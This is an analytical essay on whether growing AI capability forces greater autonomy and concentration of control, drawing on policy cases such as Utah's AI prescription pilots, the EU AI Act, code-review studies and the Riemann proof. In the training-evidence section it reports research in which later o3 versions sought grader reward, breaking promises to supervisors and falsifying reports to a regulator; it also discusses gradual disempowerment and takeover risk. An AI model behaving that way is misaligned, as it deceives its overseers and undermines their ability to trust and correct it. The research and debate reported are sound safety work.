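AI has features of both kinds. A small open-weight model on a laptop resembles the rooftop panel. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working in sync, and somebody has to direct them, but that authority need not extend beyond the data centre. AI would resemble the bomb if one copy could kill millions of people and nobody could defend against it.

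Even then, the need for strict authority might come from an earlier choice. Winner discussed plans to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel. Thieves might steal enough plutonium for a bomb as it moved between plants, and that risk would give governments grounds for searches and surveillance. Governments would need those measures only because someone had decided to recycle the plutonium. Similarly, a model that can design a deadly virus may need strict control, but its developer could have left that ability out or kept the model's parameters private.

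### When competition removes a choice

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled an old argument against it, that technology opens a door but forces nobody to walk through. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology at first, but if another group gains an advantage from it, the first group must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the other.

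Dafoe thinks scholars disagree about determinism partly because they work at different scales. Those who study a single invention find people arguing over several possible designs, and conclude that people decide. Those who compare centuries find trends that nobody seems able to stop. Both can be right if groups choose freely in the short run and competition later determines which choices survive. This competitive pressure is hard to see up close because wars are rare and people usually act before one comes, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash.

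His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. The government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan fell far behind Europe in military technology. Historians dispute how completely it gave up firearms. The sea protected Japan's choice for two centuries, until foreigners had both the means and the wish to overrule it. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had collapsed, and Japan set out to learn everything it could from the West.

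Dafoe's British example is the centralisation of electricity supply. Britain's electricity first came from many local power stations under local control, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. A national grid was cheaper, and under the strain of war Britain could no longer bear the extra cost of the local systems. Electricity was compatible with both arrangements in Winner's sense, but only the national grid survived.

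On this account, a choice that costs a country strength has a limited life. Suppose one country restricts the autonomy of its AI and a rival does not, so that each year the rival's strength grows by a factor of g relative to the first country's. If the first country is safe until the rival is B times as strong, it can keep its restrictions for

t = log B / log g

years. With B at 2, that is 70 years if the rival gains 1% a year, seven years if it gains 10%, and one year if it doubles its relative strength annually. An ocean or a nuclear deterrent raises B. A treaty that binds both countries holds g at 1, and the restrictions can then last indefinitely. If unsupervised AI makes enough expensive mistakes, g falls below 1 and competition favours the cautious country.

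The formula leaves much for politics to decide, but it also shows why the speed of AI progress matters here as much as it does to Bostrom's argument. Tokugawa Japan had generations to notice that it was falling behind, but a country whose rival doubled in strength every few months would have very little time to change its policy or negotiate.

### Intelligence, power and permission

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts most of the technical premises of those who expect centralisation. In *All Watched Over*, published on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026, he agrees that more computation produces more intelligence and that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people. He also worries that a few companies, or AI itself, could end up with most of the power by default. "But this does not determine the social or economic outcome," he writes. He argues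 that people, institutions and legislators can decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom.

Barak answers the claim that markets will force people to hand control to AI by arguing that the economy ultimately serves what people value, and that they value many things, such as gold, because other people do. AI may change those values so much that measures such as productivity no longer mean what they do now. This answer is reasonable where the customers are human. A town that prefers human judges can keep them, and no rival can take its legal business by judging faster. The answer is weaker against Dafoe, because an army can defeat an enemy that has different values.

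Barak is just as wary of centralising control for the sake of safety, whether in a government, a careful laboratory or an AI with good values. He notes that some of the threats governments have cited to justify taking away freedoms were real, including Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but that the measures still did more harm than good. He wants checks and balances built into AI from the start, because a centralised project may not give its power back. But he doesn't say which checks would restrain an AI company that had become stronger than the institutions meant to oversee it.

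Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain more of the mechanism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that policy should limit power. Companies can give a system only the access its job requires, monitor what it does and build in automatic cut-offs, so control doesn't depend on a person approving every step. In the terms used here, they would limit autonomy and also scope of action, which Codex's sandbox restricts.

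They also expect competition to help, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That puts g below 1 in the formula. The expectation is plausible as long as the company that makes an error also pays for it, but less plausible as systems become more reliable or where the harm falls on third parties.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A system with one or two of these can be a powerful tool, but he wants governments to prevent the combination of all three. He proposes strict liability for developers who build it, meaning that they would pay for any harm it does even if nobody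 can prove they were careless. Developers of more limited systems would be protected from this rule.

Liability law could change how companies compete. In the earlier example, dropping human review saved a company £10 a job but let through one serious error in every thousand jobs. If each error costs a victim £50,000, the expected harm is £50 a job. If victims have to prove negligence and only one in ten succeeds, the company expects to pay £5 a job and will drop the review. Under strict liability, it expects to pay the full £50 and will keep the review. Its competitors are under the same law, so keeping the review no longer loses the company business.

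The arithmetic fails for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Aguirre therefore adds licensing, which would require developers of the most dangerous systems to show in advance that they could control them, and legal caps on the compute used to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through the hardware. A national cap would bind domestic rivals but not foreign ones, and Aguirre accepts that lasting limits need international agreement. His proposal also relies on the chip industry staying concentrated, because the caps would be much harder to enforce if hundreds of firms could make these chips.

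Organisations other than governments can also limit the use of AI. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* observes that a medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe, an insurer can charge careless clinics more, and a hospital's buyers can reject a product. The institute draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation water. The arrangements that lasted depended on users who bore the consequences of the rules and learned from daily practice whether the rules were working. By the same logic, oncologists are best placed to judge AI in cancer medicine.

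The institute concedes that these bodies can't do anything about the concentration of frontier development in a few laboratories, because they check only how people use the models. One of its readers also pointed out that experts have their own interests. Ostrom's fishermen needed fish, but taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars may call them unsafe to protect their jobs.

### Policy: prescriptions in Utah and oversight in Europe

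Utah has been unusually explicit in deciding how much autonomy to give AI. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived those requirements for a pilot and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. In October 2026, the state went further and let an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The app scans the patient's face, asks about their medical history and can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. It refers severe cases to a doctor.

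The company's plan, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), has three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
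| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These targets provide less assurance than they seem to. If a treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, a group of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of showing no serious harm (0.97^100). If none of 500 patients were seriously harmed, that would rule out rates above about 0.6% with about 95% confidence. That is probably good enough for acne creams, whose risks doctors already know well, but far too weak for a heart drug.

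Nolla's price, which starts at $4.99 a month, creates pressure to drop physician approval. If two physicians each spent three minutes on a prescription and cost $150 an hour, their approval would cost $15. The company can afford this for 100 patients, but not permanently at that price. The state has some ways to resist this pressure. Its agreement with the company, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months, limits the company to the services in its proposal and, in line with Aguirre's proposals, bars it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output.

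An earlier Utah pilot shows that the state can be cautious but is also prepared to overrule its medical board. Doctronic, another company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. About three months after the launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By July, the medical board wanted the pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. But the programme grew, and in October *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by four companies and two health systems that had signed on.

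The board is the kind of professional body that the Cosmos Institute wants as a check on AI, but its objection did not stop the expansion. It is hard to judge from outside whether expanding was wise, since doctors know the risks but also stand to lose work. Utah's decisions did affect how much autonomy these systems had, but mostly by increasing it. Competition has barely tested the remaining limits, but it will if another state lets a rival company skip the first stage or if Nolla asks Utah to shorten it.

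The European Union has chosen a broader rule. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. The article mostly doesn't require anyone to approve each action, but for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a security camera, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems could run all day without approval and still comply, if a competent person was watching and could intervene. The law therefore does more to keep systems under human control than to limit their autonomy.

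The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for this duty for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission presented the change as part of an effort to cut red tape and make European companies more competitive. Dafoe's mechanism can operate without a law first failing in practice, because legislators can respond to the expected pressure before the law takes effect.

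### Values, resources and organisation

Developers also write values into their systems. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) bases the guidance on five values and treats faithfulness to human intent as the most fundamental. It says models should serve what people value, normally by following their instructions, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. The company also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

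The new document both restrains and extends autonomy. A model that uses judgement to fill gaps in its instructions will ask fewer questions, even if it always stops when told to. The document also centralises one part of control. Millions of users decide what the models do each day, but one company sets the boundaries that none of them can cross. OpenAI competes hard for those users, so in a sense the market is already testing its values. But the revision was only weeks old in early December 2026. The harder test will be a case in which keeping a boundary means losing a large customer, and a published document can't show in advance what OpenAI would do.

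The personal computer is Barak's example of technology that became less centralised. In the 1960s, computers were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as instruments of the military. A group of California hobbyists thought computers could be tools of liberation if they were small and cheap enough for people to own. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer industry.

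The result was only partly decentralised. By the 1990s, many companies made personal computers and each computer's owner decided what to run on it, but most of the machines used one company's operating system, Microsoft Windows. This arrangement survived competition because chips were getting cheaper and millions of people wanted to buy the computers. The market favoured what the hobbyists valued, so the case doesn't show that values can prevail against the market.

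Barak acknowledges that AI differs from the personal computer in that the most capable systems are getting bigger and run in ever larger data centres. He also thinks the United States is falling behind on open-weight models. For AI to follow the personal computer's path, either the best models must eventually run on cheap machines, or cheap models must be good enough that most people don't need the best.

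Governments can also widen access by paying for the machines. The British government funded Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 specialised chips, which opened in full in 2025. Researchers can apply for free time on it, so a university team can train models without asking a cloud company for credit. The largest commercial clusters have well over a hundred thousand chips, so Isambard-AI can support many modest projects but not a rival to the leading laboratories. The programme also gives officials the power to decide who gets the time. It runs on public money and has never had to compete with commercial providers. It competes only with other uses of that money, which a future government could decide would do more good.

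An organisation can change who makes a decision without any change in the technology. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS accuse people of benefit fraud with no employee checking the accusation. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these cases, it found no fraud in 93% of them. It stopped fully automating these decisions and put staff back in charge of them.

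MiDAS was far cruder than current AI, so its error rate is no evidence of what a modern system would do. The case is useful because an agency removed human approval and then restored it, a reversal that should be rare if Hendrycks's account of selection is right. But restoring approval was only a partial remedy, since 44% of the accusations were also wrong in the cases the agency reviewed where staff had played some part. The agency also had no competitor that could take its claimants, whereas a company's rivals might have cut their prices while it was hiring reviewers.

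### Sensible choices that add up

Only the personal computer has clearly lasted through decades of strong competition, and that competition favoured it. The recent cases still show that people can set an AI system's autonomy separately from its capability. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors accept that people make such choices, but argue that humanity could still lose its influence without any AI seizing power or anyone choosing that result.

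Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but these institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and share it. People who are needed can strike, refuse to pay or leave, so even selfish rulers have to offer them something in return. If AI does the work, fights the wars and produces the films, institutions can neglect people and lose little.

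Changes in one area can then weaken people in the others. A company that earns most of its money through AI can use that money to influence legislators. A government that taxes AI companies more than wages has less reason to listen to voters, and AI-written media may persuade the voters that all is well. Each step may be sensible on its own terms. If twenty decisions each transferred a tenth of people's remaining influence to AI, people would be left with

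0.9^20 ≈ 12%

of what they began with, although nobody had given up more than a tenth at a time.

Utah's pilots show how this might work in medicine. Letting an app prescribe acne cream is a modest step, and a state could repeat it for eczema, asthma and then blood pressure, with the same careful stages each time. But the app moves up a stage by agreeing with physicians. After twenty years of such steps, few physicians might have treated these conditions without AI, and physicians' agreement would mean much less. The Cosmos Institute's proposal has the same problem, since it relies on professionals whose knowledge comes from practice. If AI takes over the practice, the profession may keep its legal power to refuse but lose the knowledge it needs to use that power well.

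The comparison with oil states gives some support to the claim about governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states which live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and often give them less say. Norway is an important exception because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in large part because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. This suggests institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and an economy run by AI might not need them.

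People could also keep their influence by owning the AI companies through pensions or a public fund. The companies would then have to serve them even without needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the state enforces property rights, and might stop doing so if it no longer needed its citizens. This would take a large political change, and citizens would have time to resist it if it came slowly. But they might not recognise it in time, because the early stages would look like better services and higher returns.

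Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure the total effect of AI as well as approve each use, for instance by tracking how much of the economy still depends on human work and how many important decisions people still make. Utah checks whether one app agrees with physicians about acne, but its process doesn't require anyone to consider how many kinds of prescription humans should keep writing.

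## Evidence on whether capability brings autonomy with it

People could lose control of capable AI because training gave it aims that nobody chose, or because they stopped checking its work to save time. Soares's argument is about the first problem and Branwen's economic argument is about the second. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model with unwanted aims may still wait for permission before every command, and a company may let an obedient model run all night unchecked. The two arguments therefore need different evidence.

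### Whether training produces unwanted goals

Modern models gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader usually scores their attempts. A model might earn high scores by learning to do what its developers want, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

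Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of one model on about 9,000 invented documents each, including company memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described OpenAI's grader as preferring double quotation marks in code and users as preferring single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. The researchers call a model reward-seeking if its choice of quotation marks matches the grader's preference in both cases.

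The documents have to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's. When they described only one party's preferences, the models tended to attribute those preferences to everyone. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured a certain style and reasoned that the leadership must support EU law.

The team tested the method on three models, built to be loyal to the grader, to users and to the leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right loyalty. It failed with the model built to be loyal to users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

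The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did in conflicts with users, the leadership or EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against EU law. The shift towards the grader was strong on short programming problems but mixed on more realistic exercises.

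Quotation marks don't matter much, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents for one copy stated that the grader rewards finishing while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the documents for the other copy stated the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

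| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the coding tasks, the researchers measured the difference between two such rates, r₁ and r₂, as

gap = log(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) − log(r₂ / (1 − r₂))

because a plain difference in percentages can't grow much when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. Here the gap is about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing, and not honesty, roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The late version had already been breaking the promise at nearly the same high rate before it saw any documents. It became honest only after learning that honesty scored well. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to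 a regulator, gave the same pattern.

This is good evidence for Soares's claim that training can give a model a different target from the one its developers intended. It is much weaker evidence that capable systems will refuse supervision, since a model trained towards a grader's approval would tend to produce work that its supervisors like. It is more likely to make bad work look good, so people would still have to approve the work, but their approval would be a much less useful check.

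Højmark and colleagues didn't test what an approval-seeking model does when it believes nobody is scoring it. They warn that nothing would then tie its behaviour to its developers' wishes. Their method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Only the second kind would have a reason to stop seeking approval once its overseers lost their power over it. None of the o3 versions had received safety training, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

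### Whether general ability makes it worse

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Reinforcement learning by itself therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or at least not enough for this method to detect.

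One possible reason is that models differ in how varied their training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

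Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the right way to do each, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only ten. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in every task, so training can strengthen that habit 10,000 times in either case.

*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety required by a fixed factor.

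If this holds for large models, generality and reward-seeking would tend to rise together, whatever the market or the law favoured, because developers use varied training to make models general. But developers choose what the grader rewards, and they can also reward good traits across many tasks. OpenAI reported that doing this for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its models on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker ones on others, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

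An experiment could separate the two possibilities. Researchers would train several copies of a model with equal compute, vary how many kinds of task each copy learned, and reward half of the copies for honesty. They would then measure reward-seeking with Højmark and colleagues' method, and also give each copy a long task that it had reason to believe nobody would score. If reward-seeking rose with the variety of tasks even in the copies rewarded for honesty, that would support the view that it comes with general ability. If rewarding honesty removed reward-seeking with little loss of skill, developers could choose whether their capable models had it.

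### How much approval users give up

AI developers' customers decide how much checking to do, and Anthropic has published the most detailed record of those decisions. Its February 2026 study drew on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the interface other companies use to build on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and measure how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a turn.

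| Measure | Before, or for newer users | After, or for experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, autumn 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

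The length of the longest turns nearly doubled in about three months, but such turns are rare. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released a better model, so greater capability can't be the whole explanation. Users may have been learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined jobs.

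Experienced users approve less but interrupt more. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, from agreeing to each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation fits the 32% of interruptions in which users supplied missing context or a correction better than the 17% in which Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, or the 7% in which the user had enough help to continue alone.

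The comparison by experience also has a weakness. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged five or more a day. These users may have been more willing than most to turn off approvals from the start.

Harder work gets less supervision. On the interface for other companies, Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude limited itself to some extent by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains it to do this, so how often an agent asks depends partly on what its developer wants.

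Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, while Anthropic's is the time Claude ran, and a fast model can do five hours of human work in much less time. The staff figures are better evidence of how autonomy relates to ability. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell by 39%. However, those staff work for the company that makes Claude and may trust it more than other people do.

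Both sides can cite the overhang. Those who think people decide how much autonomy AI has can say that ability didn't bring autonomy automatically, because customers held some back. Those who expect autonomy to follow ability can say that customers were merely slow to grant it, and that every measure of approval in the study was falling. Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. It sells the product such laws would restrict, but its users' behaviour suggests that many people would find the requirement tiresome.

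Later figures confirm that people use these agents far more, but do not show how closely users supervise the agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* takes a more promising approach by combining records of how long Claude Code runs between human inputs with GitHub measures of output.

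A developer could test whether users grant more autonomy because a model is more capable or because they have become familiar with it. It could randomly assign new users an older model or the latest one, then compare how many in each group had turned on automatic approval by their fiftieth session. A higher share among users of the latest model would suggest that capability drives the change, while equal shares would suggest that trust grows with experience regardless of the model's capability.

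### When people can't review everything

Programming is also a good test of the bottleneck argument, because companies normally have a second person review code before they accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

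Human review did not keep up with the number of changes. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes before the order, there were 200 afterwards, so the number that people reviewed still rose by roughly half, from 89 to about 136. The number that no person reviewed rose nearly sixfold, from 11 to about 64.

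Changes written by AI waited longer for review than the same developer's other changes in the same month, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change. They attracted more comments but no more rounds of revision, and people were no less likely to review them. Amdahl's law leads us to expect longer waits when writing speeds up and reviewing doesn't. Late in the study, the company shortened the wait by starting to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so it kept pace mainly by bypassing human reviewers.

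The company did much of what Branwen's argument predicts, but because its managers ordered it to. We can't tell from He and colleagues' evidence whether competitors would have forced it to do the same. The small number of reversals is only partly reassuring, since companies reverse the mistakes they notice, and some weaknesses in code go unnoticed for years.

Elsewhere, human approval may be only a small part of the delay. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast at a company that then releases only 30% more software. If the rest of the work hasn't sped up, coding must have taken about 36% of the time for each release before AI. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%.

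The remaining time presumably includes review, but also deciding what to build, testing it with customers and making it work with other products. Removing human approval would speed up only the review. Greater autonomy also won't make people want more software than they have time to use. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest where their approval is the main delay and customers would buy the extra output. A study that recorded the hours spent at each stage, before and after a company dropped review, would show how often both conditions hold.

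Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI to both write and review academic papers in the long run, because it produces text faster than people can read it. How much a journal would lose by using AI reviewers instead of people depends on whether they notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals, suggests they often notice different things. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46% of a human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated each other more, making the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of comparisons, against 3% between humans.

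That overlap weakens Drexler's rival AI critics when they all miss the same problems. Replacing one human reviewer on a panel with an AI leaves the criticisms nearly as varied as before, but replacing all of them loses many points that people would have raised. The results therefore favour adding AI reviewers to a human panel. A company or journal that tracks only speed and obvious errors may not notice the missing criticisms.

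### Forecasting hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center has worked with Google DeepMind's AI model since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the centre's official forecasts, but people still issue those forecasts. One season is a small sample, so a few unusual storms could have affected the result.

In this report's terms, the model is a very capable tool AI. It can't issue a warning, close a port or order an evacuation. Forecasters compare its output with that of other models and publish a forecast, and local officials decide what to do. The model is a counterexample to the claim that a very capable AI must have a wide scope of action or act without approval.

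The forecasting centre is weaker evidence about competition, because its conditions favour keeping people in charge. It publishes a full set of forecasts every six hours, so spending an hour on human judgement does little harm. It also has no rival that can take over its legal role. A false alarm or a missed warning can lead to deaths, and someone has to be accountable for such errors. Forecasters must also describe dangers such as flooding, and explain the uncertainty in words that people will act on.

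Yet the model's success raises the same difficulty as advanced chess. If the official path is worse than the model's, forecasters who adjust the model's path may be adding errors. They could respond by copying the model every time, but then a person would sign each forecast without deciding the path. The centre could test whether the adjustments help by recording the model's path before a forecaster changes it and checking which version was closer to the storm's actual path. If the adjustments help, human judgement still has a practical use. If the centre keeps making them for years even though they don't, that would show that institutions can preserve a human decision even when it makes the results less accurate.

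### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI has much more freedom while working on mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematics library checked the 17 million lines within a day and declared the proof correct.

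Alpöge steered Claude's work on the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So a person chose at least part of the direction, although he was still trying to absorb the mathematics afterwards. When he had the AI write the argument in ordinary language, it produced more than 250,000 pages that he considered unreadable.

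An earlier attempt better shows how long Claude can work by itself. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with little mathematical training told a research model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left it to work for about a day and a half. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subordinate agents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new related result. Anthropic says Claude recommended having a human number theorist check the work, and two of the company's mathematicians did so.

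The system ran a command about every 54 seconds. If a person had spent one minute approving each, the approvals would have taken 40 hours, longer than the whole run. The employee would also have had little ability to judge whether each command was mathematically useful. For work of this kind, approving each step is close to worthless, and the system's autonomy did help it find the result.

The system could affect very little, however. It ran calculations, wrote programs and produced text, and a false proof would mainly have wasted computing time. Commands can do harm on a computer with access to money or private files, so the system's limited reach depended on what Anthropic connected to the machine. Limiting that access was easy in mathematics because the work needed no patients, factories or bank accounts.

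Lean also lets people check the result without following how the system reached it. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that experts still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. That is a far smaller job than reading 17 million lines, and it needs human judgement only once. Few other fields have a similar check. A computer can't check a merger or a prison sentence line by line, and Utah's prescription pilot has to rely on its system's agreement with physicians.

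The evidence is less clear on how much human direction still adds. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that in September 2026 OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 autonomous agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. This fits well with Drexler's view, in which people set the aim and machines do the detailed work. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a case where human direction didn't help. AI agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception in other models, and the best of these methods scored higher on public tests than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

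The agents had an automatic score, as Claude did with Lean, so Chen and colleagues' result is limited evidence about choosing what to research or judging work that no test can score. It suggests that when a machine can check the answer, human direction may lose its value soon after human approval does. A laboratory could measure this by giving similar open problems to AI systems with and without a mathematician guiding them, and comparing how many each group solves with the same amount of computing.

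Neither the mathematics nor the hurricane forecasts combine high autonomy with a wide scope, the combination that matters most for a takeover. Anthropic's February study offers a way to watch for it. Only 0.8% of the actions it examined appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If capability brings autonomy even where mistakes are serious, the number of irreversible actions that no person approves should grow faster than the use of agents as a whole. If firms and governments can prevent this, better models should take over more of the reversible work while people continue to approve the irreversible actions.

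## Evidence on whether computing costs concentrate AI development

Who can approve or forbid an AI system's actions depends partly on who owns the model, and training a leading model costs so much that few companies can own one. Most of that cost is fixed, because a company pays for training once, however many people use the result. If training costs F, serving a customer costs c and the model has n customers, the average cost per customer is

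F/n + c

Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on equally good models. The one with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the money, while the one with 5 million needs $200. The larger company can charge less, attract still more customers and have more left over for its next model. It also collects more records of what people ask for and where the model fails, which it can use in training.

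Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that AI concentrates power because information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy. Competition pushes its price towards zero, so the profit goes to companies with enough capital to exploit information on a large scale. They warn that, at the extreme, a single actor could end up with most of the wealth and information. They doubt that open models will prevent this if the best closed models keep their lead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from an open model.

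### The cost of being first

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but the number of operations it used gives a rough estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that number for some models, and also scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The costs below assume chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

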